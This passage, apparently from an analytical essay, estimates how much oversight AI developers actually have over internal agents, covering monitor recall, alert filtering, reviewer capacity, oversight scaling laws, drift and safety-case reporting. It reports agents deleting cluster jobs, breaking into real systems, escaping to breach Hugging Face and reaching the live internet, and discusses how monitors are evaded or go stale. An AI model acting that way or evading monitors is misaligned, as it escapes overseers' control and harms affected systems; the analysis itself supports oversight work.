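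The monitor's recall is 90%, better than the 80% the developer assumed. But the response rate is 117 out of 180, or 65%, instead of the assumed 90%. As a result, the developer stops 58.5% of the harmful actions it examines, below the 72% it projected. If it had tested only the monitor, it would have concluded that its oversight was better than expected.

Anthropic ran a small test of the filtering stage by inserting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. It reports that four reached the list for its researchers, although the filter discards 95% of the monitor's flags. With only five transcripts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that gets through runs from 28% to 99%. The filter could therefore still discard most real cases, as two of Anthropic's later tests found it did.

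The filter also held back reports of real incidents. In two cases, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, and the monitor flagged the deletions, but the filter didn't pass them on to the researchers. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the filter's emphasis on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company also changes its filters regularly without checking the effect on recall, so even a large test would soon be out of date. A developer could avoid this by rerunning the same cases after every change and adding new ones so that nobody tunes the filter to the old set.

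A test measures different things depending on where the developer inserts the case. Sending a transcript straight to the monitor tests recall and the later stages, but bypasses the software that decides which traffic the monitor receives. If staff instead run a harmless imitation of an attack from an ordinary agent account, the test also measures coverage. Multiplying that result by c would count the coverage gap twice.

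Testing the reviewers is harder than testing the software, because reviewers have to believe the cases could be real, and too many cases would reveal the test. At Anthropic, where people read about 50 transcripts a week, 144 cases that survived the automated stages would fill the queue for nearly three weeks. If the developer inserted five cases a week, a test with 200 would take 40 weeks, and the monitor would probably change before it finished. A practical compromise is to send thousands of cases through the automated stages and only a few of the survivors to people. The uncertainty about the human stage will then be much larger, and the developer should report it separately.

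### Do synthetic cases resemble real ones?

All of these rates describe synthetic attacks, but the developer wants to know about real ones. The choice of test cases can matter more than the sample size. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the monitor and the tasks fixed and measured miss rates from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the cases. A binomial interval around any one of these results would have excluded most of the others.

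Griffin and colleagues conclude that a developer needs an explicit argument that its test cases are informative about real misbehaviour. Developers commonly argue that their tests are harder than anything they expect in practice. That argument is sound if the monitor passes tests that really are harder. But a developer that makes its tests very hard may get a high miss rate and dismiss it as unrealistic, and one that makes them easier will struggle to show that they are still harder to catch than real misbehaviour.

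The developer can also compare its monitor's detection rates on synthetic and real cases by running the monitor on past incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk. Seven cases are too few to establish a general difference (the exact 95% confidence interval for the real detection rate is 29% to 96%), but they do show that the developer can't assume the synthetic rate holds for real incidents.

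Records of past incidents omit failures that nobody found, and test designers miss possibilities too. Before Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the company had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and had no intended solution within its scope. Nobody had thought of that combination, so even the full set of existing tests did not include it.

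A developer can allow for the difference by discounting the synthetic result and checking how large the discount would have to be to change its decision. If real attempts were stopped only 70% as often as synthetic ones, the 58.5% would become 41%. There will usually be little evidence for a particular discount, but leaving it out assumes that real and synthetic attempts are stopped equally often. The developer should also report results separately for each kind of test case. If the monitor catches nearly all of one kind and 70% of another, the lower figure is safer to use for attacks that the developer hasn't foreseen.

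### Measuring delay and checking that the monitor runs

For each synthetic case, the developer should record when the action took place, when the monitor read it, when a person opened it and when someone responded. The developer can then calculate how many responses would have come in time to stop harms of different speeds. In the table above, 117 responses were in time for a harm that takes nine days. If only 30 of them had come within the first day, the developer would stop 15% of one-day harms, compared with 58.5% of nine-day harms.

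The average delay can be misleading. If staff answer most flags within an hour but leave the difficult ones for weeks, the average doesn't show how many serious cases they would miss. The calculation also needs to include cases still waiting when the test ends, because dropping them would remove the slowest responses and make the company look faster than it is.

A crashed monitor raises no flags, just like a working monitor with nothing to find. To tell them apart, the developer can regularly send an obviously harmful test case through each surface. If no flag appears within the expected time, a separate system alerts staff. With hourly tests and a ten-minute limit for flags, staff would be alerted within about 70 minutes of an outage starting.

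These cases should be easy enough that a working monitor always flags them. A case that the monitor flags only 80% of the time would cause a false alert in one test out of five, and staff would soon ignore the alerts. The system that checks for the flags should also run on different machines and use different credentials from the monitor, since a fault that stopped both would produce no alert.

A regular test can succeed even when the monitor reads very little real traffic, so the developer also needs to compare the number of runs each surface sends with the number the monitor examines. It should do the same for each agent, because Anthropic has acknowledged that its set-up offers some simple ways to disable monitoring. If one agent out of thousands stopped sending transcripts, the total would hardly change.

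Neither check helps on a surface that nobody has thought to list, as happened with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### Combining the measurements

The invented developer can now replace its assumed k with an estimate from three measurements. The merged inventory contains about 90% of all runs. On those runs, the monitor examines 85% of activity weighted by danger. The developer stops 58.5% of the harmful actions that the monitor examines. The estimate is

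k = 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.585 = 0.45

Coverage is about 77%, the product of the first two numbers, if the runs missing from the inventory are unmonitored and as dangerous as the average run.

The interval for k has to allow for errors in the measurements from all four samples at once: the overlap between the inventories, the two audits and the synthetic cases. If each sample gives an interval with 98.75% confidence, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most 4 × 1.25%, or 5%. Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together therefore gives an interval for k with at least 95% confidence.

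| Quantity | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs on the merged inventory | 90% | 84.6–94.8% |
| Share of activity on those runs that the monitor examines, weighted by danger | 85% | 80.6–88.2% |
| Share of examined harmful actions that the developer stops in time | 58.5% | 49.4–67.2% |
| Effective oversight, k | 0.45 | 0.34–0.56 |

The estimated yearly risk from one irreversible act that takes nine days is now 1.1%, with a range from 0.88% to 1.33%. The developer's original projection of 0.70% is below that range, so the measurements refute it. They don't show whether the risk is acceptable, because the developer's 1% limit is within the range.

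This method of combining intervals is deliberately cautious, because it allows for every measurement being wrong in the same direction. Treating the sampling errors as independent would narrow the interval for k to roughly 0.39 to 0.50. The developer would then have little reason to think that the risk is below its limit.

Both intervals account only for random sampling error, not for mistakes in the danger weights, runs that both inventories miss for the same reason, or differences between synthetic and real attacks. The developer should vary these separately. If both inventories missed an additional 300 runs, k would be 0.34. If real attempts were also stopped only 70% as often as synthetic ones, k would be 0.24 and the yearly risk about 1.5%. Inserting more synthetic cases of the same kind would narrow the interval without making either problem less likely.

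The stage-by-stage results can also help decide what to repair. If the monitor examined every evaluation run on the inventory, k would rise to 0.53 and the risk would fall to 0.95%. If the filter instead kept every correct flag, and reviewers remained as accurate and quick as before, k would reach 0.56 and the risk would be 0.88%. The second repair gives a lower calculated risk, but it would also send the same reviewers more false alarms.

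## Can the assumed level of oversight be reached and kept?

When the hypothetical developer measured its oversight, k was about 0.45, below the 0.5 it needs. Suppose it now plans to reach the coverage of 0.9, recall of 0.8 and response rate of 0.9 that it originally assumed. Before relying on this plan, the developer should check that it has the means to carry it out.

### Five requirements

| Requirement | What the developer has to show | What falls without it |
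|---|---|---|
| Access | The monitor receives transcripts from every surface in the plan | Coverage |
| Monitoring compute | The budget covers the planned reading in the busiest week | Coverage, or recall if a cheaper monitor takes over |
| Reviewer time | Staff have at least as many hours as the alerts take | Response rate |
| Speed | A response arrives before the harm is complete | Response rate |
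| Authority | Someone on duty may stop an agent without asking first | Response rate |

Because k is a product, a high value for one factor can't make up for a zero in another. For example, a company with perfect monitors still has a k of zero if nobody is allowed to stop an agent.

The compute needed for monitoring is easy to underestimate because it depends on when the monitor reads the transcript. In a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, a monitor that reads the finished transcript once reads 100,000 tokens, while one that checks every step before it runs, with the whole transcript so far as context, reads about five million. Storing what the monitor has already processed greatly reduces the compute needed, but blocking actions in real time will usually still take more than reviewing them afterwards.

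Speed and authority depend partly on how a company is organised. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to a generic AI developer, built from public documents, whose agents write its code. One method, STPA, is used to find control actions that would be unsafe if taken wrongly or too late. With it, they found that an order to shut down an agent could arrive after the damage, either because the decision procedure is slow or because the warning is stuck in a queue.

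Offline monitoring is likely to deliver some verdicts too late, because a colleague may merge a piece of code into the company's systems before the monitor has finished checking it. The company could block every merge until the monitor has finished, but if monitoring takes half an hour, every small change might take that long too.

Carlucci and colleagues examined authority using a method called STECA, which treats published safety frameworks as the design of a control system and checks whether each action has someone to carry it out. Four actions, including pausing or restricting a model, had no named owner in the public record. The record names a role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit is finished, but no role that can withdraw it from that use.

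Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that these owners are missing inside the companies. Anthropic paused evaluations and some training in the summer of 2026, so somebody there can stop work. But those pauses followed incidents that management already knew about. A reviewer who sees something alarming overnight needs to know whether she can stop the agent herself. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

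### Reviewer time

Suppose the developer's agents complete one million runs a week and the monitor falsely flags 0.1% of them. That produces 1,000 false alerts a week, and real cases are too rare to change the total much. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take 333 hours a week, which is about nine full-time reviewers working 37.5 hours each.

Nine reviewers have just enough hours to handle the alerts, but they would be busy almost 99% of the time. If alerts arrive at random during working hours and some take much longer than others, the standard Erlang queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three hours before anyone opens an alert. A tenth reviewer cuts the wait to about 11 minutes. Neither figure allows for holidays, nights or weekends, and keeping even one reviewer on duty at all hours takes five people.

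Anthropic's reviewers get through far less than this hypothetical team would. They review about 50 transcripts a week or, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, roughly 30 summaries.

Now let the number of runs grow while the staff stays at nine.

| Runs a week | False alerts | Hours of review | Reviewers needed | Share that nine can read |
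|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 333 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 667 | 18 | 51% |
| 5 million | 5,000 | 1,667 | 45 | 20% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 3,333 | 89 | 10% |

At ten million runs, reviewers who picked alerts at random would read one in ten. The response rate would drop from 0.9 to about 0.09, k would be below 0.07, and the yearly risk would be 1.87%, close to the 2% with no oversight. Coverage would still be 90%, so a company that reported only coverage would report no change. If the reviewers read alerts in order instead, an alert that arrived at the end of the first week would wait about nine weeks.

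The developer could hire 80 more reviewers. Large companies can find that many people for a while. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. But runs can grow tenfold again much faster than a company can hire.

The developer could instead choose better which alerts people read. With everything else as planned, k stays at 0.5 or above only if those alerts include at least 77% of the real cases. A filter as strict as Anthropic's would reduce 10,000 alerts to 54, about half a week's work for one person. But it lost most of the real cases in two tests, so on that evidence it would fall short of 77%.

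Pausing every flagged run until someone has read the alert would make slow review much less dangerous. At one million runs, this would pause one run in a thousand, which most staff could tolerate. At ten million, some flagged runs would stay paused for months, and people would ask for the pause to be switched off.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) states that governing each change has to take less work as the number of changes rises, or people will skip the checks when they are busy. It proposes automating the checks that can be automated and keeping people for decisions, which are much rarer than changes. For example, a person might decide once what agents may touch on a cluster, and software would enforce that decision on every run. This is clearly the right way to deal with limited human capacity, but it makes the company depend on rules that somebody has to keep up to date.

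### What reviewers catch

Reviewers who have enough time may still fail to recognise harm. Suppose two of every thousand alerts are real. Each of nine reviewers would then see a real case about once every four and a half weeks. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time, so a team can have high accuracy without catching any real cases.

Gaube and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overseeing AI failed to notice inaccurate outputs, failed to intervene effectively, or introduced their own errors and biases. Most of those people were not reading agent transcripts, so the planned response rate of 0.9 is only an assumption until the developer has tested its own reviewers.

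The way alerts and code reach reviewers may also matter. An agent that submits code usually explains what it did and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this explanation anchors the reviewer, who then confirms the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code. They think this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The prediction is plausible, but they reached it by analysing documents and did not observe any reviewers.

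A developer could cheaply test whether the explanation makes reviewers miss flaws by hiding it from half of them and planting the same flaws in the code both halves receive. If reviewers catch 80% of flaws without the explanation and 65% with it, each half would have to judge about 140 flaws for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the explanation does make reviewers miss flaws, they could read the code first and the explanation afterwards, which would take some time but no extra staff.

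### When the overseer is weaker than the model

Most of the reading will fall to AI monitors, and a company may have to use a trusted older model to watch a stronger new one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as overseer and one as evader. An overseer rated G beats an evader rated H with probability

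1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind in the game wins about one time in 11.

They then asked whether oversight could work in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which could then check a stronger one still once it was trusted. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability, and that the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage. Oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability then succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two and 52% in four. Adding steps helps only when the overseer starts with an advantage. If the rules favour neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

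For the real games, Engels and colleagues estimated the success of this nested oversight at a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer does | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the hidden killer among six players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
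| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, evaders hardly do | 9.4% |

These rates fall further as the systems under oversight get stronger. Even the debate result is less encouraging than it looks, since random guessing would pick the right side of a single debate half the time.

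The numbers don't transfer directly to a company's monitors, because the models date from early 2025 or before, the backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to a human, and the escapes were role-played. The code game's results are also less worrying than its success rate suggests. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and overseers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

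Still, the formula can show how quickly a monitor might go out of date. A monitor that catches 80% of an agent's attempts is 241 points ahead of it. If the next agent is 100 points better at evasion and the monitor stays the same, recall falls to 69%. After a gain of 200 points, it falls to 56%. The invented developer's plan needs recall of at least 62%, so it fails once the agent has gained about 158 points, even if the monitoring hasn't changed. The developer should therefore retest its monitor for every new model, before staff start using the model widely.

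### How exceptions and trimmed rules wear oversight down

Carlucci and colleagues' third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is meant for systems that can go wrong even when no part has failed. An analyst divides the work into functions, notes how each depends on the others, and asks what happens when several vary at once within their normal range. The paper uses six functions. Four of them are a developer setting an agent a task, the agent writing and running code, staff and software checking and merging the code, and a monitor reviewing the session. The other two are providing the infrastructure and setting the rules.

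The paper finds its most important pattern in the rules, which affect all four working functions. Staff ask for exceptions to permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. Someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is reasonable, but the pressure to be productive, fatigue with false alarms and growing trust all push toward weaker oversight.

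In the invented example, suppose coverage, recall and the response rate each fall by a tenth. Exceptions reduce coverage from 90% to 81%, trimmed rules reduce recall from 80% to 72%, and heavier workloads reduce the response rate from 90% to 81%. None of these drops would cause much alarm in a monthly report, but together they lower k from 0.648 to 0.47 and raise the yearly risk above the 1% limit.

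Removing rules is especially tempting because it immediately saves reviewers' time. A rule for an event that occurs on average once every two years has about a 61% chance of catching nothing in a given year, even if it works perfectly. The developer should therefore test such a rule on synthetic cases before removing it.

Anthropic recently stopped routinely running an oversight process that checked a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. In October 2026 the company said the process had found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. It later ran the process again, with the same result. That is a fair reason to drop a duplicate check, but dropping it makes the company more dependent on the remaining reviews.

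Safeguards can fail unnoticed. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that the filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data were misconfigured and did not work for several model generations before anyone noticed.

The paper describes two other ways that oversight can weaken. A new model changes the agents' behaviour overnight, while the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. And as agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, reviewers and later agents come to see their habits as normal. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests they write will have it too and won't reveal it.

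These findings come from published descriptions of how the work should be done, although FRAM is designed for observing how people actually do it. Carlucci and colleagues say that only the developers have the data to confirm whether drift is happening or how bad it is. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately looks for exceptions to exploit. Other analysts might have defined the functions differently, and a language model suggested some of the candidate patterns, though Carlucci and colleagues discarded patterns that proved unrealistic, including one about smuggling data out. The study is good evidence about where to look for drift, but it provides none about how fast drift happens.

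### Losing the things that monitors read

Besides drift inside a company, the models themselves may become harder to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report by the institute based on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and its own analysis. The report identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. It groups what overseers can examine into four kinds: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems.

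The institute finds that existing techniques largely work well for now, and that developers would still gain by applying them more. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened where no monitor was running. But the techniques depend on properties that future models may not have. Today's models reason in text, have only a limited ability to game tests, and have internal representations that people can partly interpret. The institute thinks that these properties are likely to erode and that newer methods aren't ready to replace the techniques that depend on them.

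Some of the experts expect models that reason in hidden internal states to replace those that think in text, which would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. The experts disagreed about how much oversight would be lost and whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. For the invented developer, the second question is whether recall would stay above 62% if its monitor could no longer read the agents' reasoning.

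Written reasoning can also become less informative by accident. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because that could teach it to hide its thinking. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that the reasoning had influenced rewards in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and believed this had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors. The company had previously thought it had removed almost all such cases, but then found more.

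The institute points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing. Anyone planning next year's oversight therefore shouldn't assume this year's recall will hold without a test on next year's model.

### "Eyes on everything" as a target

Anthropic has published the most ambitious target for coverage. It aims to log all critical AI development and have AI systems analyse the logs by 1 January 2027. The goal has the same wording and date in the May 2026 and 19 October versions of Anthropic's roadmap, so the company has not weakened or postponed it.

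Anthropic also hasn't defined when it will have reached its goal. It could declare success by reading "critical" narrowly, or by keeping complete records while AI systems analyse only a small sample of them. Activity excluded from monitoring could also be a problem. According to thezvi, the monitoring described in August left out some kinds of non-coding use, though the company logged most of it. It also left out any step in which the agent used no tools, and an agent can plan or try to persuade someone in such a step.

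Under a reasonable standard, Anthropic would list the critical activities before the deadline, without waiting to see which ones it has managed to cover. For each activity, it would then show that its records match independent ones and that AI monitors analyse nearly all of its records, say 99% every week for three months. Every activity should have to pass, because an average could hide a cluster with no monitoring. The analysis should also have to find planted cases, because complete records provide little oversight if the monitors miss the problems in them.

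Anthropic has made some progress, but it is hard to measure. The company widened its offline monitoring in August, but in its update log of 19 October it reported no progress on the goal itself. It did report that it now signs all its internal token traffic, as part of a project to verify that a model's outputs come from the correct weights. Signing has already caught one harmless glitch. It makes the records more trustworthy because it is harder for anyone, including an agent, to alter the traffic unnoticed, but it doesn't show that anyone reads them.

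The schedule leaves little room for delay. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals, including this one, by then. In April, Anthropic wrote that errors in its monitoring and other processes reflected a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models.

Outsiders will also have trouble telling whether the company succeeded. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* values the roadmap for its transparency but notes that it still largely relies on self-reporting. GovAI also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. By that standard, a January announcement that the goal was 80% complete, with a list of what was missing, would be better than an unexplained claim of success.

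Even if the invented developer reached full coverage and changed nothing else, 28% of harmful actions would still get through, because the monitor would miss them or the response would come too late.

### Pilots, staged growth and warning signs

A pilot can show whether the plan works before the company depends on it. Anthropic did something similar with Model 2, which it first deployed internally only in places with better controls. A large enough pilot would also replace the invented developer's guessed false-alarm rate with a measured one. Suppose 10,000 runs produce ten false alerts. The 95% interval for the rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%, so at one million runs the company might need anywhere from five to 17 reviewers. If 100,000 runs produce 100 false alerts, the range narrows to eight to 11 reviewers.

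The pilot should include the dangerous surfaces, because evaluating agents on hacking tasks will probably set off far more alerts than routine coding. It should also last for months, because reviewers are likely to be more alert in the first two weeks than after 5,000 false alarms.

After that, the developer could let agent use grow in stages and require oversight to be ready before each one. For example, it might double the number of runs only when reviewers have cleared every serious alert within a day for four weeks, the monitor has passed a fresh test on the current model, and the reviewers for the next stage are trained. Growing from one million runs to ten million takes between three and four doublings, and each gives the company a chance to stop. But a competitor that doesn't wait will get more work out of its agents, so managers will be under pressure to waive the conditions, and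 the developer should decide in advance who may do so.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest operational measures that would reveal drift, including monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Age matters because exceptions rarely end by themselves. A developer that grants 20 exceptions a week and never closes any will have 1,040 open after a year. If each one expires after 30 days, about 86 will be open at any time, few enough for someone to read through.

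Some measures can improve even when oversight has weakened. If the average time per alert falls from 20 minutes to five, the reviewers may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading. Planted cases would distinguish the two. A drop in the number of alerts could mean better-behaved agents, a trimmed rule or a monitor that has lost access to a surface.

Each warning sign also needs a response agreed beforehand. The invented developer could freeze growth in agent use when a serious alert has waited more than a day for review, and cut the number of runs if the backlog is still growing a week later. Cutting runs is the only immediate remedy for a shortage of reviewers, since halving the runs halves the new alerts. It requires someone with the authority to reduce the work agents do for the rest of the company.

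## What must be published for others to check the assumption?

The invented developer can compare its monitoring log with its billing records, but a regulator or an outside forecaster can't. They depend on what the developer tells them, so the developer has to state its coverage assumption precisely enough that someone could show it was wrong if it were.

A safety case states the conditions under which its argument holds, and assumptions about oversight coverage belong among them. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected capability gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and must prepare a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance. A coverage assumption needs a similar limit, because agents, monitors and surfaces all change.

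Suppose the invented developer has now put a monitor on every evaluation run it knows about. It examines all the runs on its merged inventory, which are about 90% of the total. In its tests it stopped 58.5% of the harmful actions it examined, so keeping k at 0.5 requires coverage of 0.5 / 0.585, or about 85.5%. (The earlier break-even level of 69% relied on the assumed recall and response rate.) It could record the assumption like this:

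| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Monitors examine at least 85.5% of harmful actions by internal agents |
| Claim it supports | The yearly risk from one irreversible act that takes nine days is at most 1% |
| Evidence | Two inventories, which together list an estimated 84.6–94.8% of runs, and an audit that found a monitor's verdict on every sampled run |
| Owner | The head of monitoring, who may stop new agents from launching |
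| Expiry date | 90 days after the audit |
| Events that withdraw it sooner | Staff start using a new model, someone finds a surface that is not on the inventory, or a monitor is down for more than a day |

The owner needs the power to act, because otherwise the agents could keep running after the assumption stopped holding. The lower end of the interval in the evidence entry is already below 85.5%, which is a weakness. The same entry for DeepMind's premise about human employees would have contained little more than an analogy.

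### Looking for reasons it might be false

A developer filling in this record will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter that habit. The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed it, and DeepMind's outside reviewers used it. Under this method, the developer explains why the evidence for each step of its argument is sufficient, then lists and investigates reasons the step might be false, called defeaters.

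If the evidence refutes a defeater, the developer keeps the defeater and the evidence in the record so that later reviewers can see why it dismissed the doubt. If the defeater turns out to be true, the developer has to repair the system or weaken the claim. Some doubts will remain unresolved, and the developer has to argue that these are too small to change the decision.

Three defeaters for the coverage assumption might be:

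| Defeater | How the developer investigates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can switch off its own monitor | Staff try to do so from an ordinary agent account | Refuted for coding, not yet tested for evaluations |
| Both inventories miss agents that engineers launch from private scripts | Staff search network logs for unknown machines that contact a model server | Unresolved |
| Unlisted runs are more dangerous than listed ones | Staff calculate how much more dangerous they would have to be | About 1.5 times is enough to break the assumption |

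Under the earlier tipping-point formula, the assumption fails once unlisted runs are 1.5 times as dangerous as listed ones. That factor is easy to believe, because runs that nobody has listed probably have fewer restrictions too. The developer should therefore treat the assumption as unsupported, even though its best estimate of coverage is 90%. If it found more of the missing runs and its inventory reached 97% of the total, the assumption would hold until unlisted runs were about 5.5 times as dangerous as listed ones.

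### Five recommendations for reporting

Few outsiders will see a full record like this one. GovAI makes five recommendations about offline monitoring that, if followed, would let outsiders do much of the calculation themselves.

| Recommendation to companies | What an outsider could work out |
|---|---|
| Report the fraction of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | The coverage of each surface, including the worst |
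| Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review | How many attacks survive both the monitor and its filters |
| Report the fraction of those attacks that reviewers escalate | How often people recognise the harm in front of them |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Which harms would be over before anyone noticed |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | How far to trust the results of the attack tests |

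The invented developer would report that coverage is 90%, that 72% of synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, and that reviewers escalate 90% of those. If its timing data showed that 90% of the escalations came soon enough to stop a nine-day harm, an outsider could multiply the four numbers to get a k of about 0.53, and put the yearly risk at 0.95%.

The list could also include the number of test attacks, which outsiders need to calculate uncertainty intervals for the rates. They also need some account of where harm is most likely, or they have to guess how to weight the surfaces. The list could also add how long staff take to respond after detection, since the time to detection doesn't include this.

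OpenAI has since published some of these figures for single incidents. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a faulty network setting. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors in place, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that once someone decides to stop a research job, a system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

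These times are short, but they come from one real case and one replay of an attack that OpenAI already knew about. An outsider would need the spread of times over many cases, including the slow ones.

OpenAI's statements about coverage have become broader but less exact. In March it reported 99.9% coverage of internal coding traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". "All" could mean that a monitor reads every transcript or that every deployment has a monitor reading some of its transcripts.

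OpenAI's Control Room could help outsiders check the assumed level of oversight. A research job must get an ID from Control Room before a model will generate anything, and if Control Room fails, the models refuse every request. The IDs therefore provide a count of research jobs that doesn't depend on the monitors. If OpenAI published the share of those jobs for which a monitor had read the full transcript, outsiders would have a measured coverage figure for its research systems.

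### What the safety frameworks commit to

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

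The criteria closest to an oversight assumption concern pairs of thresholds, one for the danger, such as how well a model can hack, and one for how well the safeguards work. If a model crosses the first, the company must meet the second and should explain why doing so keeps the risk within its limit. Coverage would be a natural choice for the second threshold. For example, a framework might allow agents that can work unsupervised for a day to run only where monitors examine 95% of what they do.

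To explain why 95% is enough, a company must first state how much risk it accepts. Every company scored below 25% on stating this, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to judge whether planned safeguards are adequate or whether a company has kept its commitments.

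The evaluation covered written commitments, not actual practice, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. Several companies have also changed their policies since December 2025. But a reader who wants to know what level of oversight a company relies on needs it in writing, and a company with excellent monitors but a vague framework hasn't provided that.

### An objection from safety engineers

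Safety cases could help because they require a developer to set out its argument, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. In older industries, developers start a safety case before building the system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because test planes didn't crash.

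The break-ins of 2026 support this objection because they happened during evaluations, before a safety case that began at deployment would have applied.

Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case that attached evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect the two. Developers can easily do the same with oversight by citing "we monitor 99.9% of coding traffic" as evidence that "the risk from internal agents is low". To connect the two, they would have to explain why the harm would occur in coding traffic and why the monitor would detect it.

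Their other worry is "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision they have already made. This has happened before. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall that a review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted this danger. They also acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. An assumption record could become paperwork in the same way if its owner renewed it every 90 days without repeating the audit.

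### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety cases for an earlier stage, though not for the whole life of a model. The company argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

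*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the requirements. The documentation has to cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

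Much of this resembles the assumption record. The dissent report serves as the search for defeaters, and the senior leader in charge of the run serves as the owner. OpenAI would count safety in that leader's performance review. If a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, which protects the response rate when reviewers are overwhelmed.

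The proposal calls for monitors with high recall, but 卜's account mentions no minimum for recall or coverage. A team could satisfy the proposal with a monitor that catches almost every problem in what it reads but reads only part of the run. The proposal gives auditors enough access to verify the safety case, so they could ask how much of the run the monitor reads.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. This is a serious limit, because staff give agents the most access to the company's systems after training. By November, according to Raj, OpenAI had extended the idea somewhat by requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations.

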